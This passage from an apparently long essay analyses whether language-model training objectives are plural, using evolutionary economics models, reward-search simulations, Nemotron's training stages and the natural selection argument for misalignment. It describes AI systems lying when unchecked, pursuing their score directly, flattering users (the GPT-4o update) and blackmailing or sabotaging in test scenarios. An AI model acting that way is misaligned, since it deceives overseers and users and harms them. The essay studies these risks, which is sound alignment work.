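Take an animal that always underestimates the gain by 0.1. Then m(t) = t + 0.1, the condition becomes −y + 0.1 = 0, and the best appetite is y = 0.1. Three meals show why:

| Meal | Estimated gain | True gain | y = 0 | y = 0.1 | y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
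| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | eats | eats | eats |
| B | −0.05 | 0.05 | refuses | eats | eats |
| C | −0.15 | −0.05 | refuses | refuses | eats |
| Total true gain | | | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without an appetite the animal misses meal B, and with too large an appetite it eats meal C, which harms it.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that valuing outcomes alone (y = 0) is optimal if the animal processes its information flawlessly and, apart from coincidences, only if it does. An animal that reasons badly could still do best with y = 0 if its errors happened to cancel out exactly at the point of indifference, but almost any change in its surroundings would stop them from cancelling.

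An appetite can still help an animal that has excellent information about only one side of the choice. Suppose the animal knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, and this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it refuses is always 1/3, but its clue about that chance is noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it takes both clues at face value, it succeeds 50% of the time with no appetite and about 52.5% of the time with the best appetite, which is 1/3. If it knew that its chance after refusing was always 1/3, it would succeed 55.6% of the time without any appetite. The appetite therefore recovers a little under half of the success the animal loses by not knowing this.

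The strength of a drive in this model depends more on the animal's errors than on how much the action matters. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is. If m(t) = a + bt, the best appetite is a/b, where b measures how closely the estimate tracks the truth. With a = 0.1, the best appetite is 0.1 when b = 1 but 0.4 when b = 0.25. Samuelson and Swinkels apply this to blinking. People can barely hold their eyes open for more than a few seconds, and they are unlikely to have reliable information that they should.

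The same reasoning applies to some fears that look irrational. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, which uses invented figures, a person who enters a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat one survive and learn from the illness not to do it again, whereas people who cross the swamp safely notice nothing wrong. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

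A single objective can even produce inner conflict. A taste for steak affects both whether people go on a dangerous hunt and whether they eat a steak in front of them. If they judge the dangers of the hunt better than the benefits of the meal, no single strength of appetite suits both decisions. One solution is a moderate appetite plus some distress at leaving a visible steak uneaten. People with both traits may eat the steak and wish they had never seen it. Samuelson and Swinkels consider this kind of temptation useful, not an evolutionary mistake.

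### Why not simply want offspring?

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from a similar question and divide the relevant information into facts that stay the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, and local facts, such as where the prey is today. Individuals can observe the local facts but aren't born knowing the lasting ones. For example, nobody is born knowing that a couple's immune systems affect the health of their children, but people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other.

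In Rayo and Robson's simplest case, an individual chooses an amount x, and its fitness is −(x − σ)², which is highest when x equals some unknown ideal amount σ. Evolutionary history points to the value s for σ, and the individual's own observations point to t. If s deserves a share λ of the weight, the best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t. Let x be grams of fat a day, with s = 100, t = 60 and λ = 0.75. The best choice is then 75 + 15 = 90. An individual who cared only about offspring and knew only t would eat 60. Selection can correct this by adding a taste, so that the individual maximizes

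offspring − 3 × (x − 100)²

where 3 is λ/(1 − λ). The individual who expects σ to be 60 now chooses 90, without ever learning what history had to teach about fat. The more reliable the evolutionary information is compared with the individual's own, the larger the multiplier. Rayo and Robson prove that under their assumptions wanting offspring alone is generically not optimal, whereas for a fully informed individual it would be. They also remark that this arrangement may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, which include contraception. In a revised version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) use the model to help explain the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanied rising incomes.

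Individuals would do badly if they instead had to learn by trial which foods lead to more children, as the economist Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. Each individual has only a few children, so it would often draw the wrong conclusion from them. It does better with a built-in liking for the kinds of consumption that usually lead to children, which in effect draws on the experience of many ancestors. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) gives the model behind this argument, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it doesn't know. With the right likings, it can adapt quickly to any such options by a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities.

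Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example of the problem. Option A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and to one otherwise. Option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and to one otherwise. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever brought more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. It therefore picks the worse option a third of the time, which an individual born with a preference for A never does.

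If reproduction is asexual, those born preferring A average 5/3 ≈ 1.67 children each, and those who experiment average (2/3)(5/3) + (1/3)(4/3) = 14/9 ≈ 1.56. If the two groups started out equal in number, those born preferring A would be about twice as numerous as the experimenters after ten generations.

Robson compares built-in likings to the way Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, chose its moves. Deep Blue could rarely look ahead to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and gave points for the pieces and features of the resulting position. A program like this gives points for a knight even though its makers care only about winning.

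### A computer search for the best rewards

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) with simulated animals, which they call agents. Each agent has a built-in reward function, which assigns a number to its situation and corresponds to an animal's inborn likes and dislikes. Over its lifetime, the agent learns to act in ways that collect more reward. The outer objective, which the agent never sees, is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime.

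The agents live on a 6 × 6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Two boxes sit in different corners of the grid, and their positions stay fixed throughout an agent's life but differ between agents. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only then, because the food escapes afterwards. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent is always hungry except for one step after a meal.

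Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. The reward functions depended on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box. In the "constant" condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps, and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, they lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half of their lives. For each condition, Singh and colleagues compared the best reward function overall with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

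| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best for eating only | Step: best | Step: best for eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function also rewarded opening boxes. In the constant condition, the reward for a half-open box was 0.1 or 0.2. In the step condition it was −0.01, which was still better than the −0.05 for being hungry in any other situation. Agents with this reward function opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when doing so brought them no food. By the time food appeared, they knew where the boxes were and how to reach them.

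Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat.

The second experiment had a larger effect. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, and a worm is at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and its way of learning assumes that what it currently observes is all it needs to know. It therefore expects worms where it has found them before. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward of the form

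reward = f × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + n × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards it for doing things that it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | f | n | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

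A bird that wanted only worms usually got stuck and did far worse than one that wanted nothing. The best bird gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as food and ate about 375 times as many worms as the bird that wanted only worms.

These experiments have limits as evidence about evolution. Singh and colleagues searched through the reward functions by computer, with no mutation or inheritance, and they chose which terms the functions could include. The search could find curiosity because they had included a term for novelty. But the search set that term's weight, and could have set it to zero.

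### Many motives from one objective

A process with one constant objective can therefore favour creatures with many different drives, such as an appetite, a fear of snakes and an interest in boxes. Sotala may still be right that people want many things because selection never consistently favoured any one thing, but the variety of human desires can't confirm this, because a perfectly consistent objective could have produced the same variety.

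The models also change the explanation of why humans didn't internalize fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky attributes this mostly to evolution's inability to redesign a brain. He argues that a human engineer who had just built a brain capable of planning would have given it one goal, along with the accumulated knowledge of what serves that goal, and removed the old drives. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an engineer who couldn't supply that knowledge would have to keep the drives. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* similarly suggests that aiming explicitly at fitness would probably have been a poor design on its own, so several layers of drives worked better.

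However, the models only partly explain human goals. They show why people want food as well as descendants, but the creatures in them usually still want descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, success is always worth 1, and a type that placed no value on it would do worse. In the fat example, the person's utility is offspring minus a penalty for an unusual diet. Someone like that would give up some expected children for a good dinner, but would be delighted to have fifty more without giving anything up. Most men who could donate sperm show no interest in having more children that way.

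*Thou Art Godshatter* gives a further explanation for this. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so selection could not have favoured ancestors for pursuing it as a goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people have long understood what grandchildren are. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that a simple desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have followed fitness better than the collection of drives we have. The commenter felt a little better picturing a couple of grandchildren than picturing none, but felt worse picturing a hundred. The reply was that evolution may have given people this desire to some degree.

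### What a better-informed learner would need

Extra drives help in these models because the learner is limited. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities involved would do strictly better if it wanted only to maximize its expected number of descendants than if it also valued food and sex. Singh and colleagues likewise say that an agent could learn the best behaviour from a plain reward for fitness if it lived long enough in unchanging surroundings and its learning method was guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually. What it ate while learning would still count towards its fitness, so faster learning could remain an advantage.

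Suppose the animal with y = 0.1 later learns to estimate gains exactly but keeps its appetite. When it finds a meal with a true gain of −0.05, y + δ = 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it eats the meal although it knows the meal is bad for it. The appetite that was ideal when the animal was ignorant is now a proxy that sometimes conflicts with the objective, even though only the animal's knowledge has changed.

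Selection couldn't solve this by supplying the knowledge in advance. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, selection can fairly easily adjust an animal's taste for carrots a little and keep the version that works. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body would require searching through vastly more possibilities. They estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar takes a couple of dozen pages, whereas even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would take thousands.

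The small size of the genome makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that each feature that selection built into the brain had to fit into a handful of genes, which could only influence how circuits formed later. They explain human honesty this way: a complete guide to when lying is safe would not fit, so selection sometimes produced people who really cared about being honest instead. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that in most animals the genome is the only channel between generations, because whatever an animal has learned is lost when it dies.

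Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have no such bottleneck. Training adjusts the same parameters that store what the model knows, and the next training step starts from them. Language models also start with far more relevant knowledge, because developers first train them to predict enormous quantities of text and only later train them on scores for their answers and actions. According to the LessWrong post on selective breeding, no genome contains a concept of inclusive fitness, but Anthropic's model Claude can give an excellent definition of it. Anthropic has also written a document describing the values it wants Claude to have, partly so that the model will learn those concepts. A language model therefore has much of the theory before developers start rewarding its behaviour, whereas humans had their drives millions of years before they had the theory.

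This removes one obstacle to internalizing the outer objective but doesn't ensure that a model will do so. The post about selective breeding warns that a model can have a concept of human welfare that is barely connected to its motives. Before its later training, a model that had memorized the whole document about its values could still play characters who reject them. In the grandchildren example, people likewise understood a possible goal without adopting it. The commenter suspects that some obstacles carry over to AI training, including limited time for planning and the tendency of any gradual process to adapt existing machinery. Others are probably weaker, because fewer steps lie between a model's parameters and its concepts than between genes and a person's plans.

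The model would also still be ignorant of some things. Suppose a model that writes computer programs can't see the tests its developers will run on them, and it underestimates by 0.1 how much a careful check for errors improves its chance of passing. An inclination to check that is worth 0.1 to the model would offset the mistake, just as the appetite did. But training could instead correct the estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels's result depends on ruling out that second fix, which is why their animal has to apply the same rule to every clue. For a genome, adjusting a taste is much easier than adjusting a belief. For gradient descent, both are changes to parameters, and the economists' models don't determine which one it will make. A well-informed AI could even come to pursue its score directly.

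### The argument without a count of objectives

The two routes also show that a motive can't always be inferred from a score. One animal might have an appetite of 0.1 and underestimate every gain by 0.1, while another has no appetite and estimates every gain correctly. Both eat exactly when the true gain is positive, so selection doesn't favor either, although only the second has internalized the objective. Their behavior would differ if the first animal's estimates improved.

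This makes it possible to state the natural selection argument, or at least its core, without mentioning how many objectives there are:

1. Training favours some ways of behaving in the situations that it includes.
2. Several different goals can lead to that behaviour in those situations.
3. A good score therefore doesn't determine why a system scores well.
4. In other situations, the same goals can lead to very different behaviour.

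For example, developers can train a model to answer truthfully only where they can check the answers. The resulting model may always tell the truth, or it may pursue some other goal and lie only when the developers can't check. Both models would score perfectly, so which one the developers get depends on other tendencies of the learning process, such as a bias toward solutions that are simple or easy to reach from the model's current state.

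In this version, it doesn't matter whether the score was for truthfulness alone or for twenty things at once, since none of the four steps depends on the number of objectives. The objective doesn't even have to be definite. In the CoinRun game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "getting the coin" and "getting to the end of the level" describe the training objective equally well, and it is hard to say what would make one of them correct. The argument depends only on both goals having earned the same rewards.

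Because the four steps are this general, they support only the weak conclusion. The learning process might still strongly favour the intended goal, and the alternatives might not be catastrophic.

### Does the human case add evidence?

If this argument stands on its own, it isn't clear what the human example adds. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has questioned whether the fact that people don't care only about their genes is a reason for concern. If evolution had produced creatures that cared only about preserving their genes, the analogy would suggest that training tends to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their parameter values. Such systems would have obvious reasons to resist their developers, and Garfinkel finds that prospect more worrying. But if finding that humans cared only about their genes would be a reason to worry more, finding that they don't can't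 also be a reason to worry more.

For example, suppose someone thinks evolved creatures are equally likely to care only about their genes or to care about other things too, and would put the risk from AI at 80% in the first case and 60% in the second. Before learning anything about humans, this person should put the risk at 70%. Learning that humans care about other things lowers it to 60%.

Garfinkel wasn't sure that the argument was sound, and its soundness depends on how evolution is matched to training. He matches genes with parameter values. Proponents of the natural selection argument match fitness with the outer objective, so they would compare a creature that cares only about fitness to a model that cares only about what its training scored. Whether that would be better or worse than what we observe depends on the score. If the score captured exactly what the developers wanted, such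 a model would be desirable, and humans are then a discouraging precedent. If the score was flawed, a model devoted to it could be dangerous.

Garfinkel prefers to look at how particular human motives turned out. Natural selection selected against setting oneself on fire, and people want to avoid it. Killing is a harder case. On high estimates, our ancestors killed an average of about 0.25 people each, and most people today are still very reluctant to kill anyone. But strong incentives can overcome this reluctance, a small minority hardly feel it, and it is weaker for methods unlike the ancestral ones, such as a drone strike. Garfinkel gives human evolution a B− as a precedent for training AI systems not to murder people.

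One person who replied to Garfinkel thought even this was too generous unless the AI systems trained in situations similar to those of early humans. This person considered the human case hardly evidence of anything once one has accepted the abstract argument, mainly because AI developers are trying to solve the problem and evolution wasn't. The human case could still be a counterexample for someone who expects a learning process to settle on the intended goal because that goal is the simplest. However, the models suggest that it might be a poor counterexample for AI. A goal that is simple to state can still be a bad guide for an animal that doesn't know how to achieve it, and a language model may know much more about its own objective than any early human knew about fitness.

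## In what senses is a language model's training objective plural?

A language model goes through several kinds of training in turn, each with its own score. "Its objective" could mean any one of these scores, some combination of them, or what the developers hoped the scores would bring about. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes every stage for one of the company's models, which has about 120 billion parameters and which anyone can download.

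### One model from the first stage to the last

In the first stage, the model learned to predict text, training on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss was −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. NVIDIA added a loss for predicting tokens further ahead, with a weight of 0.3, and a small penalty for relying too heavily on some parts of the network. After 20 trillion tokens, the company switched from a diverse mixture of text to one with mostly high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia.

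In the second stage, the model learned to imitate over 7 million examples of good answers, many of which came from other AI models. The loss for each token was still −log p, but NVIDIA averaged it in two ways. It began by averaging over all tokens, so long answers counted for more than short ones. This made the model markedly worse at giving short answers to long inputs, so NVIDIA added a second phase in which every conversation had equal weight. A change like this can reverse which of two models scores better. Suppose there are only two examples, one with an answer of 900 tokens and one with an answer of 100:

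| | Loss per token, long answer | Loss per token, short answer | Average over tokens | Average over conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

A lower loss is better, so model A wins by the first average and model B by the second.

A written specification also influenced this stage, though only indirectly. For prompts that raised safety problems, NVIDIA used classifiers to pick a response policy, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. It then generated example answers that followed the policy. The loss measured how closely the model matched those answers, not whether it followed the policy.

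The next stage was reinforcement learning in 21 environments, including mathematics, programming, science and puzzles, mostly with automatic checks. One environment discouraged needless refusals, and another trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. On 2% of the prompts, and later 1%, the reward also depended on the length of the response. The model produced 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average, much as natural selection favours variants that do better than their competitors.

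In a separate stage, the model fixed bugs in real software projects. It received a reward if its fix passed the project's tests and nothing otherwise. The last stage to change the main network used a preference model, an AI model that NVIDIA had trained on people's choices between answers. The preference model also followed written principles that guided behaviour on subjects such as safety. NVIDIA had used the same preference model earlier, alongside the automatic checks.

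| Stage | One number | Constant over time | One kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | yes | the formula, but not the mixture of text | almost |
| Imitating answers | yes | no | yes |
| Automatic checks in 21 environments | yes | not quite | no |
| Software tests | yes | yes | yes |
| Preference model | yes | yes | depends on the description |
| Whole of training | only at any one moment | no | no |

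The automatic checks changed slightly, since the share of prompts that rewarded short answers fell and the problems became harder. The preference model's entry is ambiguous in the same way as the dairy farmer's cows, because its score measures one thing if we call it "approval" but several if we list what people approve of, such as accuracy, clarity and tact.

### Why a weighted sum is one objective

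Developers often combine several losses within a stage. In the simplest case, the total is

L = w1·L1 + w2·L2

with fixed weights w1 and w2. For example, NVIDIA trained a smaller model partly to copy the predictions of a larger one, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes. Matching the larger model's probabilities had a weight of 0.9, and predicting the actual next token had a weight of 0.1.

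L is a single number for any setting of the parameters, so it ranks all possible versions of the model on one scale. The weights on the two losses determine how much a change in each one affects L. In NVIDIA's case, lowering the first loss by 0.1 reduced L as much as lowering the second by 0.9. Gradient descent changes the parameters in the same way whether a developer wrote L as one formula or as the sum of two.

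The number of terms in an objective is therefore weak evidence of whether it is plural. The loss for predicting text is an average over tokens, so if a fifth of the tokens are computer code, the loss equals 0.2 × (average loss on code) + 0.8 × (average loss on everything else). Choosing a mixture of text amounts to choosing weights. Any sum with fixed weights, including the chatbot's score, is one number and one constant standard, whatever kinds of outcome it combines.

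### Why successive stages are not

Take a model with a single parameter, θ, and two losses:

L1 = θ²  
L2 = (θ − 1)²

L1 is lowest at θ = 0 and L2 at θ = 1. If a developer trains on the equally weighted sum ½L1 + ½L2, the slope is 2θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 0.5, so θ settles there. If the developer instead trains on L1 until θ stops changing and then does the same with L2, θ goes to 0 and then to 1. If L2 comes first, θ ends at 0.

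No fixed weighted sum that includes L1 would have given 1, because the minimum of w1·L1 + w2·L2 is at w2/(w1 + w2), which is below 1 whenever both weights are positive. Stopping the second stage early can produce a value of θ that looks like a compromise. If each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, θ is 0.49 after three steps and 0.89 after ten. The value after three steps is close to the 0.5 that an equal sum gives, but only because of when the developer stopped.

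A later stage can also include a penalty for moving away from its starting point, which makes part of its objective depend on what the earlier stages produced. With L2 + kθ², the second stage ends at θ = 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k = 1. Reinforcement learning often includes such a penalty, usually for departing from the probabilities of the model that the stage started with. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated the later training of a small open model called OLMo 2, lists one with a coefficient of 0.01.

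The one-parameter example exaggerates how much a later stage erases. If we add a second parameter, φ, and let L1 = θ² + φ², the first stage sets both parameters to 0. L2 stays the same and doesn't depend on φ, so the second stage moves θ to 1 but leaves φ at 0.

Later training sometimes erases the effects of a language model's earlier training and sometimes leaves them in place. After a stage of training on software projects, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 33.5 on a test of very long inputs, and NVIDIA needed a short recovery stage to raise the score to 81.0. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained models on one set of preferences and then on another. The effect on the first set ranged from partial loss to improvement. The later updates were almost at right angles to the earlier objective, much as a change in θ is to φ. Google DeepMind's interpretability team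 found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from predicting text and imitating answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though the team does not extend this to other models. Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about its constitution, which describes its intended values, brought improvements that lasted through reinforcement learning.

The order also matters because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which depend on its earlier training, whereas imitation uses fixed examples. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with automatic checks could make a model much stronger but cause a later stage, in which it learned from a teacher model, to damage it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several sequences of stages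 because studying only one can't separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. Developers don't agree on an order. NVIDIA used the preference model last, whereas Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put preference training before the automatic checks.

Training on two objectives in succession can fail to optimize both, even when a single model could. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) gives a small example in which some parameter values are best for both imitation and preference training, but training on one and then the other never reaches them.

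One could describe the whole process with a single formula, "L1 until time T, then L2", but this is only a schedule. It doesn't rank finished models, and NVIDIA describes no overall sum that does. Some stages are separate for practical reasons. NVIDIA trained on software repairs separately because they take much longer to generate than other tasks and would have delayed the rest. For most other tasks, it had switched from separate stages to training on them all at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that this was more stable and that separate stages often made some abilities worse.

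The closest thing to an overall standard is the developers' judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets the specifications they want. They compare whole models when they make these decisions, but they can weigh the test results differently each time.

### Four kinds of plurality

People who call a training objective plural could mean any of four things, and not all of them have a counterpart in natural selection.

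| Kind of plurality | In training | In natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks under one standard | Predicting recipes, proofs and code, with the same loss for each | Finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates, all of which affect the number of gene copies |
| Many standards | Matching an example, passing a test, pleasing a preference model | Only if we describe selection by the traits it favours |
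| Standards that conflict | Avoiding needless refusals and resisting jailbreaks, when a request is ambiguous | Some genes in an organism gain from a trait that harms the spread of others |
| A standard that changes | A new way of averaging the loss, or a new stage | The favoured traits change, but the rule of out-reproducing rivals does not |

Many standards can apply without conflicting. A correct, readable program can pass its tests and also get a high score from the preference model. Standards conflict when no available behaviour is best by all of them. For example, a question about a dangerous chemical might come from a student or from someone disguising a harmful request, and the model can't both answer it in full and refuse.

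Animals face trade-offs too, but most can be resolved by a single standard, reproductive success. Suppose a bright tail lowers a bird's chance of surviving to breed from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the number of offspring a surviving bird has from 4 to 6. The expected number of offspring rises from 0.5 × 4 = 2 to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so selection favours the tail. There is no comparable standard for how much harmlessness to trade for helpfulness in a chatbot, so developers have to choose the weights.

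Conflicts between genes are a closer counterpart. In many plants, the genes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, pass to the next generation only through seeds. Selection can therefore favour mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen, and also genes in the cell nucleus that restore pollen production. The same rule applies to both sets of genes but favours opposite effects on the plant.

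Language model training differs most from natural selection in that its standard of success can change. NVIDIA changed that standard when it moved from imitation to software tests. Soot changed which peppered moths survived, but success still meant leaving offspring.

### The computed objective and the intended one

The *computed objective* is the quantity that the training code calculates, and the *intended objective* is what the developers want the model to do or pursue. The two diverged in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

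OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and it says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the models behave. An update that made one of its models flatter users more had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Most of the automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages such flattery.

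The model missed the intended objective, but it may have done well on the computed one, since user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The opposite can also happen. If a developer wants programs that work but one of the tests contains a mistake, a model that aims to write working programs may fail that test. It has not internalized the computed objective, which is to pass the tests, but it has the goal the developer intended.

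A model that misses its objective can therefore be a failure or a success from the developers' point of view. According to the natural selection argument, models will not internalize their *outer* objective, which is the computed one. Natural selection has no intended objective, so humans can only be a precedent for missing a computed one. Predicting that developers won't get what they want also requires showing that the goals a model learns instead will differ from the intended ones.

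The number of objectives may also depend on whether we count what training computes or what developers intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used one written constitution in three ways. The model first learned to predict documents that described the constitution's rules, then imitated answers that followed them, and finally received rewards from an AI judge that checked its answers against them. Training therefore used three computed objectives for one intended standard. A preference model, by contrast, computes one score to stand in for many things that people want. Counting the computed objectives in a training run therefore doesn't tell us how many things the developers wanted, or whether a model with a single learned goal would have missed any of them.

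## Does a plural training objective weaken the inference?

Several critics of the natural selection argument expect AI training to turn out better than evolution did. Some point out that developers can reward many wanted traits or train a model in many kinds of situations. If they are right, a plural objective could help. But Sotala's prediction about AI depends on training having a more unitary objective than evolution had.

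### Holding the target still

Sotala expects an AI with a fixed criterion, such as a picture classifier, to stick to its target more closely than humans did. He expects the same of an AI trained to act on human values "and nothing else", because it would lack the competing desires that lead people to put other things ahead of having children.

This prediction needs a constant objective that measures one kind of outcome. A picture classifier may have one, but Nemotron 3 Super didn't, because its training had a series of stages that were scored differently. If shifting criteria explain why humans want many things, they should have a similar effect on a model with that history. Sotala's reasoning therefore gives no grounds for expecting today's language models to match their target better than humans did. By that reasoning, they may even do worse, because the standard of success changed during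 Nemotron's training but not during evolution. "Human values" wouldn't be a single objective either, because the phrase covers honesty, kindness, freedom and much else.

Sotala also claims that humans still care about the mixture of things they were selected to care about, and this claim holds even when there are several objectives. A creature selected to care about several things hasn't failed if it sometimes puts one ahead of another. By the same reasoning, a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless should go on caring about all three.

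But such a model could behave very differently after a distribution shift. Suppose it values honesty at 5 points and success at a task at anywhere from 0 to 100. In training, no lie would gain it more than 3 points, so it always tells the truth. Later it runs a large project in which one lie would gain it 20 points, and it lies, even though its values and their weights haven't changed. Developers who had seen only honest answers couldn't have told whether it valued honesty at 5 points or at 500.

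### Breeding for the traits one wants

Natural selection could favour honesty or kindness only when they helped genes to spread, whereas a trainer can reward them directly. The LessWrong post on selective breeding uses this difference to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dogs respond to human faces with a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

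Breeders can also favour traits that would never have survived in the wild, such as the size of a teacup dog. The post suggests that trainers could similarly reward a model for behaving better than any human does. Parents have no such control over a child, because lying, stealing or humiliating someone can feel good and nobody can turn that feeling off.

A breeder who wants several traits has to compromise on each. Suppose only one puppy in 100 will become a parent. If the breeder cares only about gentleness, the gentlest 1% can breed. If herding ability matters as well, and the two traits are unrelated, the breeder can demand only the top 10% on each, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three unrelated traits, the cutoff is about the top 22% on each. Gradient descent avoids much of this compromise because it adjusts every parameter directly instead of selecting among finished individuals. The post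 adds that gradient descent, unlike breeding, doesn't have to wait for useful mutations.

An experiment at OpenAI supports the idea that rewarding desired traits works. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as law and education, and wrote criteria for a good response to each. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. They trained a second model with the same amount of computation, but only on ordinary tasks.

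The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by others, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Another version, in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Breeding usually has narrower effects, since selecting dogs for gentleness with children doesn't normally make them better at herding.

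But the improvements were in behaviour, and the same good behaviour can come from different goals. The post about breeding raises this problem with its own example. Superintelligent dogs might fill the world with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could, and might ignore, alter or kill the existing humans. Breeders selected dogs for attachment to people, but never had to distinguish this from attachment to whoever provides food and affection, because people provided both.

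Rewarding several desired traits can also go wrong if one of them is a poor choice. Chatbots sometimes encourage a user's delusions, which the post attributes to developers also training them to be enjoyable to talk to.

Anthropic had mixed results when it trained directly on the behaviour it wanted. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When they instead used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI resisted in both sets of examples, so something other than the behaviour a breeder would have selected made the difference.

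A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised *users* about their ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the best of these and did better on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. By contrast, training on scenarios close to the test lowered the rate of blackmail and sabotage but did not reduce misbehaviour on Kutasov and colleagues' held-out measures. Selecting for one visible behaviour may therefore change little beyond that behaviour.

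### Pope's alternative to comparing objectives

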